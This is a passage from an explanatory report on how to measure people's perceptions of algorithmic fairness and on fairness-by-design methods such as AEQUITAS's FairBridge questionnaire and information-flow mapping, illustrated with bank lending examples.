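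The organisers of an audit need to choose the comparisons in advance and collect every result, including equal fares. If they only ask the public for screenshots of unfair prices, the results can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Loans are harder to audit than taxi fares because a false application can be illegal and a genuine one may appear on the applicant's credit record.

### Ethical limits

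Researchers can't create real unfairness in order to study it. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the researchers could tell workers at the end that their results had been random. A bank that refused loans at random for a study couldn't undo the harm as easily, because an applicant might already have turned down a house or taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

It is more defensible to study decisions the institution would have made anyway, or to compare two honest versions of a letter or process. Even then, researchers shouldn't create a comparison group by withholding an explanation or appeal that people are entitled to. If early results show that one version causes clear harm, researchers should stop using it.

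People who depend on an institution may also feel they can't refuse to take part. A benefit claimant needs to know that declining won't affect her payments, and the staff who decide her case shouldn't know whether she agreed. Small precautions matter too. In the 2017 study, the interviewers didn't record food pantry clients because the setting was sensitive. In the food-sharing experiment, the researchers asked about allergies and removed items containing gluten from two participants' sessions.

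Researchers also need to decide beforehand what to do if they discover a mistake. If an interview reveals that a bank refused someone because of another person's debt, it would be wrong to record her anger for a study and leave the refusal in place. The researcher should tell her how to challenge the decision and, with her consent, alert the bank. Her later ratings will no longer show how people feel when nobody corrects the error, and researchers have to accept that loss.

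## Checking whether the answers can be trusted

Suppose applicants give a bank's loan software an average of 5 out of 7 for fairness. That score means little if they misunderstood the lending rule, would answer differently next week, were mainly pleased to get a loan, or would have rated a biased system just as highly. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but they have to plan most of the checks before the survey goes out because they need extra questions or extra groups of participants.

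### Comprehension

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test, dating from 2019 and 2020, of whether the public understands fairness metrics. The test presented metrics as rules for a human decision-maker, so that opinions about algorithms wouldn't influence the answers. In the first survey, 147 members of an American web panel read about demographic parity as a rule for hiring, for employee awards or for judging student art. In the hiring version, the share of job offers going to women had to equal the share of applicants who were women.

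Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule allows. One asked whether a manager who follows it can always make offers only to the best-qualified applicants. The correct answer is no, because if 60 men and 40 women apply for ten jobs, the rule requires six offers to men and four to women, even if seven of the ten best applicants are men.

The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would have scored at least 3.5 on average. Of the 146 participants who said how they had answered, 57 had relied partly or entirely on their own ideas of fairness, instead of only on the rule they were reading about. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, compared with 7.1 for those who had used only the rule.

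The second survey gave 349 people one of four hiring rules, this time with pictures. Besides demographic parity, the rules were:

- equal opportunity, phrased as equal shares of qualified men and women who get no offer
- equal shares of unqualified men and women who do get an offer
- equalised odds, which combines the two rules above

The answers were much less consistent than before, so Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that fitted poorly with the others. That left four to eight questions for each rule, and participants answered 53% of them correctly. People with a degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Those who read about equal opportunity scored 11 points lower than those who read about demographic parity.

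The wording may explain part of that difference. Saying that 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women get no offer is the same as saying that 80% of each do, but the negative version draws attention to the rejection of qualified candidates, and several participants wrote that they couldn't see why anyone would turn such a candidate down. The study had no positive version for comparison, so it doesn't show that equal opportunity is inherently harder to understand.

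People who understood the rule better also tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second survey found the same pattern, but the correlation was only 0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a metric may see the trade-offs it involves. They also worry that those who understand least will be least likely to protest. The pattern could also arise because confused participants tend to select "agree". Researchers could test whether understanding changes opinions by giving a random half of participants a longer explanation and comparing the two halves' views.

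A 2026 study by Luo, Ghanta and colleagues suggests that people can learn these concepts with enough help. Its participants did well on a quiz after long individual sessions with researchers. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because the quizzes differed and most of the 2026 participants had a degree. Still, the low scores in 2020 probably reflect the limits of a short online explanation as well as the difficulty of the metrics.

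Asking people whether they understood can't replace the quiz. In the second survey, participants' confidence was unrelated to their scores. Asking them to explain the rule in their own words worked better. Those who explained it correctly got 83% of the quiz questions right. In most studies, it is enough to ask two or three questions about consequences, one for an explanation, and one about whether people applied the given rule.

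If many people fail the quiz in a pilot, the explanation needs rewriting. Excluding those who fail can distort the sample. Suppose half of 200 participants have a degree, and 75% of them pass, compared with 45% of the others. The exclusions would leave 120 people, 62.5% of whom have a degree. The bank would have removed many of the people whose view of its decisions it most needs. It should instead show how ratings vary with quiz scores.

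### Stability over time

People may understand a question and still answer it differently on another day. Cronbach's alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting, so researchers can't use it to detect this and have to ask the question again later.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with their positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the repetition less obvious.

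The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and three were difficult. In one difficult pair, patient A had waited five years for a kidney and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had waited three years and would gain 20. The patients also differed in weight, in how many hours they would be able to work, and in whether an elderly relative depended on them.

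People departed from their own most common choice at most 1% of the time for the easy pairs and about 12% to 14% of the time for the difficult ones. The paper's abstract gives 18% as the upper figure, but the results tables show about 14%. Only five of the 52 people were completely consistent on all six pairs. In the smaller study, which analysed 19 people, participants departed from their usual choice about 10% of the time on the one pair that clearly divided them.

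Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but she will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A study that asks a question twice and counts changed answers will therefore report more inconsistency than one that counts departures from each person's usual answer. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which measure each one uses.

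The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic and used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the choice (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43 for the difficult pairs). The method may partly produce this correlation, because the weights were estimated from the participants' own choices.

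Haste doesn't seem to have made people's answers inconsistent. Leaving out the fastest answers made no clear difference, and on the difficult pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. There was also no good evidence that the number of differences between patients overwhelmed people. The patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five characteristics, and 99% of answers to that pair were stable.

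Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs. Models fitted to an artificial decision-maker with a perfectly consistent rule matched on only 89%, because sixty choices are too few to recover a rule exactly, so people were more consistent than the 80% suggests. Models of different people matched on 73%, but the researchers had fitted those to all of a person's sessions, which makes them less noisy. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

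The percentages don't apply directly to judgments of fairness. The participants had no stake in the decision, they lived mainly in the United States, and each question concerned two individuals. Rating the refusal of one's own application on a seven-point scale is a quite different task. Boerstler and colleagues say that results could differ for other topics, other question formats and people with a personal stake.

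The finding about close decisions is more likely to carry over, especially to studies in which people choose between two models or two applicants. This is a problem for adaptive methods that infer a person's fairness rule, because they get the most information from questions near the point where the person would switch options, and those are the questions she is most likely to answer differently if asked again. A bank that uses one of these methods should repeat some of the close comparisons on another day and check whether the method infers the same rule.

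### Error, learning and uncertainty

A changed answer can have several causes, and they call for different responses. Suppose a bank asks three people in five weekly sessions whether model A or model B is fairer:

| Answers | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, A, A | An error, such as misreading a figure | Show her the unusual answer and ask if she stands by it |
| B, B, A, A, A | Learning | Ask what changed her mind, and use her later view if she has a reason for it |
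| A, B, B, A, B | Real uncertainty | Record her as undecided |

Someone answering by coin toss would give the same answer at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases, so the pattern of answers isn't enough, and the researcher has to ask people why they changed. In the larger kidney study, participants had to confirm each choice in a separate window. On the repeated pairs, they went back less than 2% of the time, which suggests that few of the changes were misclicks.

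Averaging many answers reduces the effect of errors, but it can hide learning and uncertainty. If people's ratings rise from 3 to 5 after they learn how an appeal works, the average of 4 describes neither their first impression nor their informed view. Uncertainty also matters when opinion is evenly divided. Participants chose patient A in the pair above 52.9% of the time, but so many people changed their minds that this majority is too narrow to base a policy on.

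For most surveys, it is enough to repeat three or four questions, including at least one that people found difficult, after one or two weeks. The interval should be long enough for participants to forget their exact answers. If something relevant happens in between, such as a decision on an appeal, participants may have good reason to change their ratings, and the researcher shouldn't count the change as unreliability.

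### Self-interest

Wang, Harper and Zhu showed in an experiment that people rate a decision as fairer when it benefits them. Later studies have tested whether a good explanation can offset a bad outcome.

One of them concerned a fictional system that recommends whether to hire a candidate. Participants saw a recommendation with one of five explanations:

- a similar candidate who had received the same result
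- statistics on how the system treats different kinds of candidates
- plus and minus signs showing how much each factor counted
- changes that would have made a positive recommendation more likely
- a certificate saying that experts had tested the system for bias and found that it met the requirements

The explanations helped people understand the result, some styles more than others. But perceived fairness depended mainly on what the system had recommended, even though the certificate explicitly described the system as fair.

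In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 929 people in Germany. Participants read that an AI system would divide tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. They entered their preferences and waited while the system appeared to process everyone's answers. The 40 others did not exist, and each participant got what they wanted in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

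Before the result, a third of the participants saw an empty screen, a third saw a short list of the factors considered, and a third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network. Getting the preferred option clearly raised ratings of both distributive and procedural fairness. The explanations made no overall difference to these ratings, and they didn't matter more to participants who didn't get their preferred option.

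Esch and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times as probable the data are under a model that includes an effect as under one that leaves it out. For the outcome's effect on procedural fairness, the value was about 3 followed by 153 zeros. This leaves no reasonable doubt that the effect exists, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large an effect is. The design also made it easier to find an effect of the outcome than of explanation, since every participant experienced both good and bad results but only one level of explanation.

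Another reason not to conclude that explanations are useless is that the texts described how the system worked in general, not why each participant had missed out. Learning that the bank counted a debt twice gives a refused applicant information she can use, which a diagram of a neural network doesn't.

Researchers have also varied who makes the decision. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a human lecturer or an AI system had assigned them a university course topic, although the procedure was the same. The result affected their perceptions, but the supposed decision-maker did not. *For me or against me*, by contrast, reports that participants in six experiments, 2,794 people in total, considered an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from AI than from a human, partly because they saw AI as unemotional. The findings of a survey that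 compares human and automated decisions could therefore depend on how many respondents had received an unfavourable decision.

Outcome favourability can be a legitimate influence on fairness judgements rather than a bias. If a system is supposed to give people the garden plots they ask for, someone who gets the wrong plot has some evidence that it works badly. An applicant with an excellent record has better grounds to object to a refusal than one with large unpaid debts. To separate merit from self-interest, researchers need to vary both. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* describes an experiment on a personnel decision that did this by varying the candidate's characteristics, the recommendation, the decision-maker and the explanation.

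The simplest remedy is to record the outcome and report each group separately. Suppose approved applicants rate a bank 5.5 and refused applicants rate it 3.5. If the approval rate increases from 50% to 70%, the average rating rises from 4.5 to 4.9 even though neither group has changed its view. Managers might attribute the rise to a new explanation introduced at the same time. Recalculating the second average with the old approval rate would give 4.5 again and show that the explanation had no visible effect.

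Researchers can also check the answers by asking participants to judge the procedure before they know the result, or to judge the same decision when it affects someone else. If an applicant finds a rule fair for her neighbour but unfair for herself, the researcher can ask what the difference is. The applicant may have no good answer, or she may point to something in her file that the rule ignores.

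### Sensitivity to real unfairness

People who understand the question, answer consistently and have nothing to gain may still rate a biased system as highly as a fair one. To test for this, a researcher needs at least two systems, one of them known to be unfair. The researcher also has to vary the presentation separately from the system. In the simplest design, people are randomly assigned to four groups, and each group judges either the fair or the unfair system, with or without an explanation.

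Here is a possible result for two versions of a bank's software, on a seven-point scale:

| | Fair system | Unfair system | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| With explanation | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

With the explanation, people can barely tell the fair system from the unfair one, because it raised the unfair system's rating by 1.7 points and the fair system's by only 0.7. A bank that looked only at the average increase of 1.2 points would miss this. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a random person judging the fair system would give a higher rating than a random person judging the unfair one about 71% of the time without the explanation. With it, this falls to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

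Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, object to the common idea that explanations should make people think better of a system, because this idea assumes that the system is fair. They argue that a good explanation should increase perceived fairness only if the system is fair. The bank's explanation is popular but fails by that standard.

The most important number is the change in the gap, here −1.0. With 100 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval is about −1.6 to −0.4, so the bank could be fairly sure that the explanation made people less discerning. Detecting such a change takes about four times as many participants as detecting a simple difference of the same size between two groups, so a small study may miss it.

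The design also requires the researcher to say what makes the unfair system unfair. If it violates a disputed standard, such as equal approval rates, participants who rate it highly may just disagree with the researcher. Clear violations are better. The bank's unfair version could treat two applicants with identical finances differently because of their race, or use another person's debts by mistake. A separate question about whether race should count would show which participants accept the standard.

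### What explanations reveal and conceal

Dodge and colleagues used this kind of design in their 2018 experiment with crowd workers, though every worker received some explanation. The software predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. One version was trained on the raw data and treated being African American as a sign of higher risk. The other was trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce the racial bias. With the processed data, the model's weight for being African American fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no influence, and its accuracy stayed at about 67%.

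Each participant judged six cases from one version of the model, all explained in the same style. The study used the first four styles from the hiring experiment. Plus and minus signs and group statistics describe the model as a whole, while a similar case and a list of changes concern the individual defendant. Two of the six defendants were drawn from those for whom the raw-data model would have made a different prediction if their race had been different.

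On average, people noticed the unfairness. They rated the version with the processed data as fairer, and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Explanations of the individual case revealed this dependence better than descriptions of the whole model did. The list of changes was the clearest explanation, since it could show explicitly that a Black defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white.

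But a third of the participants saw nothing wrong with using race, or were neutral about it. They didn't rate the biased model as less fair than the processed one, even when the explanation revealed the role of race. Their ratings reflected a different standard of fairness, which a better explanation might not change. Dodge and colleagues also found that people who already trusted machine learning became more confident in the software's fairness when they saw a description of the whole model. Such a description could reassure them without revealing an unfair decision.

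These details are less certain than the main result. Each combination of model and explanation had only about 20 participants. The advantage of listing changes for the raw-data model became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for participants' views on race.

Unfairness is harder to see when a model uses a substitute for race or gender, such as part-time work. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not this indirect kind. With either kind, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Additional disclosures helped people recognize indirect bias and make fairer decisions themselves. If most of a bank's part-time applicants are women, it would make sense to tell participants so, since a list of factors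 alone doesn't show whom those factors disadvantage.

Noticing a possible bias doesn't ensure a better decision either. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who saw which features had influenced an AI system's recommendations and could then accept or override them. The explanations changed how fair people thought the system was, which was related to how often they followed it, but didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted relevant information. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. A loan officer could likewise reverse a correct decision because a word in the explanation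 looked suspicious.

Explanations can also affect some dimensions of fairness more than others. For *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) invited 801 people to apply to a company for well-paid places in future market studies. An algorithm handled the selection. The researchers divided applicants into eight groups to test two ways of improving the algorithm's image: giving more information about how it worked, and making it seem more human. Both mainly affected ratings of interpersonal and informational fairness.

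That pattern is reasonable, because a clearer and friendlier message does treat applicants better in those respects. But combining the ratings can be misleading. If a new letter raises a bank's scores for respect and information from 3 to 5 while distributive and procedural fairness stay at 3, the average of the four rises from 3 to 4 even though the bank's decisions haven't changed. Ochmann and colleagues were testing the presentation, so their results don't show whether applicants would have noticed a biased selection rule.

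Researchers can reduce false reassurance by letting people say that they don't know. The questionnaire in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) asks participants whether they had enough information to judge if the procedures were fair. If an applicant rates the bank's fairness 5 out of 7 but says she couldn't really judge, she is expressing goodwill, and the bank shouldn't count her rating as evidence about its lending rule. Researchers still need to check a "yes" against the unfair version of the system, because people can feel well informed by an explanation that leaves out the problem.

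### What a study should report

A reader can judge the answers only if the researchers publish enough about how they got them. For a study of perceived fairness, that includes:

- the exact wording of the scenario, explanation and questions, in every language used
- how many people started, dropped out, failed a check or were excluded, with their outcomes and education where known
- the comprehension questions, the share of correct answers for each, and the ratings with and without the people who did badly
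- how many participants said they had used their own idea of fairness instead of the rule provided
- which questions were repeated, after how long, and how often people changed their answers to easy and difficult ones
- what people said about why they had changed their minds
- ratings for those who benefited from the decision and those who didn't, as well as the overall average
- whether participants judged a system known to be unfair, by what standard it was unfair, and how much lower they rated it
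- separate results for each dimension of fairness and each version of the explanation, with confidence intervals
- which analyses the researchers had planned before they saw the data

Few studies will have the money for every check. A bank that surveys 200 refused applicants once can include a short quiz and record what they were refused, but it may be unable to contact them again or show them a second system. If so, it should state that it doesn't know how stable the ratings are or whether they would fall if the software became biased.

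## What fairness by design requires of developers

In fairness by design, a team decides what fair treatment requires before it builds a system, and then holds each later decision to those requirements. Teams that only correct bias have three standard options, which are to change the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model's outputs. AEQUITAS, an EU-funded research project on fair AI, warns that changing the outputs may reduce accuracy and may require data on protected characteristics that the law doesn't allow the system to use. All three corrections leave the system's purpose, the application form and the appeals process unchanged.

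Suppose a bank collects only last month's income from applicants, so its model turns down most seasonal workers who apply in winter. Of 100 such applicants, 60 would repay. The bank approves 60% of everyone else, so it lowers the cut-off for seasonal workers until it approves 60 of them too. If last month's income doesn't help predict which of them can repay, those 60 are close to a random draw from the 100. Collecting a full year's income might have given the result in the bottom row.

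| | Seasonal workers approved | Approved who would repay | Refused who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Better form | 60 | 54 | 6 |

Both versions satisfy demographic parity, but only the better form prevents most of the bank's 24 mistaken refusals. Developers will not find that form by adjusting the model.

Building in fairness from the start is often only an ideal. Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues point out in *AI-fairness* that developers usually inherit datasets and algorithms. For a team in that position, fairness by design means being willing to reopen earlier decisions, such as which questions to put on the form.

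### Decisions at each stage

There is no standard list of stages. The table shows one way for a bank to divide the work.

| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Whether to use software, for what, and what fair treatment requires | Head of lending, after consulting applicants and lawyers | Purpose, requirements and rejected alternatives |
| Data | What to collect, and whom it must cover | Product manager, with credit staff and data scientists | Sources, known gaps and reasons for each input |
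| Model | Which metric to apply, and how much accuracy to give up for it | Head of lending, using options from data scientists | Results for every candidate model, and the reason for the choice |
| Interface | What applicants and loan officers see, and what they can correct | Designers, with loan officers and complaints staff | Tested screens and letters, and the changes made |
| Release | Whether the system meets the requirements | A manager outside the team who can stop the release | Signed decision that lists any unmet requirement |
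| Monitoring | What result triggers a repair or a shutdown | A named owner of the system | Log of measurements, complaints and actions |

When framing the problem, the bank has to be free to conclude that it shouldn't build the software. It should also write requirements that someone can check, such as "applicants can correct a wrong entry before the decision". User studies can supply many of these requirements.

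Gaps in the data are hard to repair later. AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview* reports that most of the unfairness in the project's six test cases began with biased or incomplete data. Adding artificial records helped with groups that had too few real ones, but the gains levelled off for groups that made up less than about 5% of the dataset. A bank with very few young applicants in its records may therefore have to collect more data or leave young people's applications to staff.

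The choice of fairness metric determines who gets loans, so the person who is responsible for the bank's lending should make it. Managers are tempted to leave it to data scientists because it looks like a technical task. The record should include the models the bank rejected, since a reader can't judge a trade-off from the chosen model alone.

A release requirement needs to set a limit and say how certain the developer must be that the model meets it. Suppose the bank allows a gap of up to five percentage points between two groups in the share of repayers it approves. In a test with 200 repayers from each group, it approves about 80% of them and finds a gap of three points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the real gap could be twice the limit. With 3,100 repayers in each group, the interval would be about 1 to 5 points, which is within the limit. If the bank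 doesn't decide in advance how certain it must be, a model that exceeds the limit can easily pass a small test.

The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its monitoring after release should include reviewing some refusals by hand, as well as tracking approval rates and complaints.

Many banks will buy their software. The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) notes that the boundary is often unclear in practice, for instance when a customer adapts a system after delivery. A bank that buys a model still decides what to use it for and what to write in its letters. To make the release decision properly, it needs a contract that gives it the provider's test results.

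### FairBridge

AEQUITAS developed methods for several of these stages, although its documentation says there is "no such thing as a consolidated method" for fair-by-design AI. Legal and social guidance tends to set broad requirements without explaining how to measure them, while technical methods usually deal with one phase of development. Ciatto and colleagues first tried to get experts from different fields to agree on a method. They abandoned this approach because the literature was too large and the experts needed too much time to align their knowledge.

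Their alternative, FairBridge, is a questionnaire. Experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write the questions and the permitted answers, and can keep extending it. "Business users", who are responsible for decisions about the system, answer the questions. "Technical users" run the necessary analyses and build what the business users decide on.

The questions form a branching graph. Each question leads to its possible answers, and each answer leads to another question or ends the questionnaire. General questions come before specific ones. The experts see the whole graph, but a manager sees only the path that her answers open up. Ciatto and colleagues give a sample path for an organisation that has data but no model yet:

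1. Do you have data and an algorithm, only data, or neither?
2. Where is the dataset?
3. Which of its columns are sensitive? A script lists the columns and flags the likely ones.
4. Which notion of fairness do you want? The options include independence, which corresponds to demographic parity, and separation, which compares error rates.
5. Which metric do you want? A script suggests those that fit the previous answer.
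6. Which of the measured biases do you want to correct? The list has an entry for each combination of sensitive column and metric.

A bank that selected age, gender and two metrics would see four entries at this last question. Later questions would cover choosing a correction method and training the model.

Scripts can also add charts, prefill answers, or mark an answer as recommended or discouraged and explain why. Ciatto and colleagues want FairBridge to support decision-makers without replacing them, but a busy manager may accept whatever the software recommends. The record should show which answers the software suggested and why the manager accepted them.

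The sample path leaves out a problem that a real bank would face immediately. The bank would have repayment data only for people who received a loan, so it couldn't calculate equal opportunity for all its past applicants. Someone has to notice this before question 5 and decide whether to choose another metric or collect better evidence.

Ciatto and colleagues expect sociologists to gather applicants' concerns through surveys, focus groups and participatory experiments, and to turn those concerns into questions. Applicants don't answer the questionnaire themselves, so whether FairBridge reflects what they think depends on this work, which happens outside FairBridge.

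The 2025 paper presents the sample as a deliberately simplified illustration and leaves the full software to future work. AIODP, a European platform for sharing AI tools, now describes FairBridge as an engine inside the AEQUITAS Experimenter, a program for running fairness tests. It can also help organisations produce compliance documents.

### Mapping information flows

FairBridge helps a manager make decisions about a system, but she also needs to know how the system and the people around it make decisions. AEQUITAS maps this process using two elements, sites and channels. A site is a piece of information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist. A channel is a step that turns one piece of information into another. It can be a program that ranks candidates or a recruiter who decides whom to phone, and the map treats both alike.

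Brännström and colleagues list six steps:

1. **Sketching.** Interview the people involved, read the documentation and draw the process roughly.
2. **Refinement.** Turn the sketches into a consistent map in which every channel has inputs and outputs.
3. **Types and roles.** Describe what each channel does, such as filtering or ranking, and name who is responsible for it.
4. **Bias and decisions.** Examine each channel for ways in which it could depart from its stated function.
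5. **Stakeholders and risk.** Connect the decisions to the people they affect and to possible harms.
6. **Analysis.** Use the map to assess matters such as transparency, human oversight and legal duties, or to compare possible remedies.

Stakeholders mainly contribute to the sketches, correct the map and help decide which harms to examine. The modellers do most of the work in steps 4 and 5. They look for harms by following possible biases forward through the map and tracing bad outcomes back to their sources. The map's arrows can't form a loop, so a bank that retrains its model on its own past decisions would have to draw the new model as a separate part of the map.

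Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) describe an earlier, five-step version of the method in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer at a recruitment company whose software matches candidates in a database to vacancies. The software extracts features from CVs and job descriptions, removes gendered language, scores the match and adjusts the score for the candidate's distance from the employer.

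The interviews revealed misunderstandings that a test of the model would have missed. Recruiters wrote job descriptions without knowing that the software didn't use theirs when the client had supplied one. They thought of the software as a search tool, while its developers saw it as a ranking tool. The software showed recruiters an ordered list without scores, so they couldn't tell how close the first and tenth candidates were.

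The map also showed the limits of the company's precautions. Taking out gendered language could eliminate one source of discrimination in the software, but it couldn't affect a recruiter who assumed that the client wanted a man, or a client who actually wanted one. The distance adjustment could disadvantage people from certain neighbourhoods even though it worked as intended. The researchers recommended removing it, adapting it to the vacancy or testing its effects.

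A map can show that a route to discrimination exists, but not that anyone has been harmed by it. It can also falsely reassure developers. The researchers thought career gaps couldn't lead to discrimination because the software doesn't record dates of employment. But someone who spent five years raising children may have fewer jobs and skills to list, which could lower her score even without dates. The researchers didn't interview candidates, who might have raised this.

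The 2026 study applied the six steps to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A chatbot interviews candidates, a separate module scores each answer, and recruiters receive a ranked list. The provider's own tests had detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most commonly used scoring models. Brännström and colleagues agreed that the risk in those models looked low, because each one scores a single answer out of context.

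The researchers also found problems outside the models. Human assessors sometimes scored candidates instead of the models, and they read the whole interview, which gave them more clues about who the candidate was. The tool didn't show recruiters which scores came from people. Recruiters also couldn't change a score, so accepting the ranking took much less effort than disagreeing with it. The candidates the researchers interviewed didn't realise that the friendly chatbot had no part in evaluating them. The provider's risk assessment had focused on the models' accuracy and fairness, and its tests and plans didn't fully address these other problems.

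### Three other tools

Developers can also choose simpler tools than those of AEQUITAS.

| Tool | What the team does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in Design | Imagines how one principle of fairness affects one stakeholder | Written cards and ratings of each principle's importance |
| Fairness checklist from 2020 | Works through tasks at six stages of development | Documented criteria, assessments and plans |
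| Alan Turing Institute workbook | Examines possible biases and agrees on a definition of fairness | A bias self-assessment and a fairness position statement |

*Methodology and Tools For Designing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Zhang, 2023) describes Fairness in Design, a card game and online tool from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A team describes its product and picks a card for the type of application. Each member then plays a stakeholder, possibly someone who never uses the product, draws one of ten fairness principles, and writes down what could go right or wrong for that stakeholder. The team then shuffles the answers, reads them out anonymously, discusses them and rates the principles.

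Anonymity should make it easier for a junior engineer to criticise the product. But the ten principles come from the machine learning literature and are rules such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. None is about a respectful letter or the right to appeal. The engineer also has to guess what a refused applicant would think, and may guess wrong.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) present the checklist in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They developed it with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they held 27 workshops in which practitioners commented on a draft and discussed how a team might use it. The draft had between six and 14 items for each of six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch. One item was "Define fairness criteria".

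Madaio and colleagues considered the problems other industries have had with checklists. Airline pilots used to skip or combine items that seemed redundant, sometimes with catastrophic results, and surgeons at first refused to use checklists. The researchers also noted that many AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, which make hard decisions look like a formality. They preferred the approach used in structural engineering, where a checklist can confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. The practitioners thought a fairness checklist could help individuals who were already pushing for fairness in their companies, if it fitted the team's way of working and the organisation supported it.

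The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote its workbook *AI Fairness in Practice* mainly for the public sector. It covers fairness in the data, the application's purpose, the model's design, the choice of metric, the way people use the system and the wider social conditions that shape a project. In the workbook's position statement, a team explains in plain language which definition of fairness it chose and why. The statement is a useful record for the model stage because people outside the team can read it and object.

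### Evidence that the tools change products

The evidence is limited. Zhang tested Fairness in Design with 24 researchers and engineers who had worked on AI. They rated their own abilities before and after using it. Afterwards, 14 felt able to make decisions about fairness in their projects, compared with six before. Their average rating of their ability to spot fairness concerns rose by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which was significant at the 95% level. The increases for choosing a suitable criterion and for seeing other people's perspectives were significant only at the 90% level.

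Zhang concludes that the tool is effective, but the study shows only that participants felt more capable. It describes no comparison group, so an hour's conversation about fairness without the cards might have had the same effect. Zhang acknowledges that what people report about themselves often differs from what they do, and nobody checked whether the participants' products changed.

The 2020 study of the checklist collected practitioners' views on its design and possible use, and didn't compare products built with and without it. The Turing workbook is guidance rather than an experiment. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) presents another method for examining a whole process. Participants in its evaluation valued the broad view but wanted a clearer account of fairness. Their feedback is useful to the method's designers, but it isn't evidence that the method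 leads to a fairer product.

AEQUITAS comes closer. The recruitment company in the 2025 study found the map accurate and planned to use it to train staff, though the paper doesn't report that the company changed the distance adjustment. In another of the project's cases, a hospital wanted AI to help identify child abuse and neglect. The team examined whether this could amount to social scoring, which the AI Act restricts, along with other ethical and legal limits. It then designed a tool that draws on clinical manuals to support staff and makes no predictions about families.

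This is the clearest example of a fairness method changing what a team built, because the team changed the system's purpose and not just a threshold. But it is a single, self-reported case, and the overview doesn't show what the hospital would have built otherwise or whether families are better off.

The project also reports that, in a controlled test environment, bias corrections in its recruitment cases reduced gaps between groups while maintaining the models' performance. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, AEQUITAS methods are also used in EU guidance for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. Adoption by officials may spread the methods, but it isn't evidence that they work.

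In a better study, researchers could ask 40 teams to write down their plans for a product, then give half of them a fairness tool and the other half an ordinary planning meeting of the same length. Outsiders who did not know which teams had used the tool could then compare each team's plans from before and after the session. Six months later, the researchers could check which of the planned changes had reached the product.

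### The meaning in EU consumer law

In EU consumer law, "fairness by design" usually concerns how a company sells to people and designs its website or app. The typical problem is a dark pattern, an interface that pushes people towards a choice they wouldn't otherwise make. A bank could approve loans without any gap between groups and still hide the button for declining its expensive payment insurance, or it could have an honest app and a discriminatory lending model. This meaning overlaps with fairness between groups where a company uses customer data to set personal prices.

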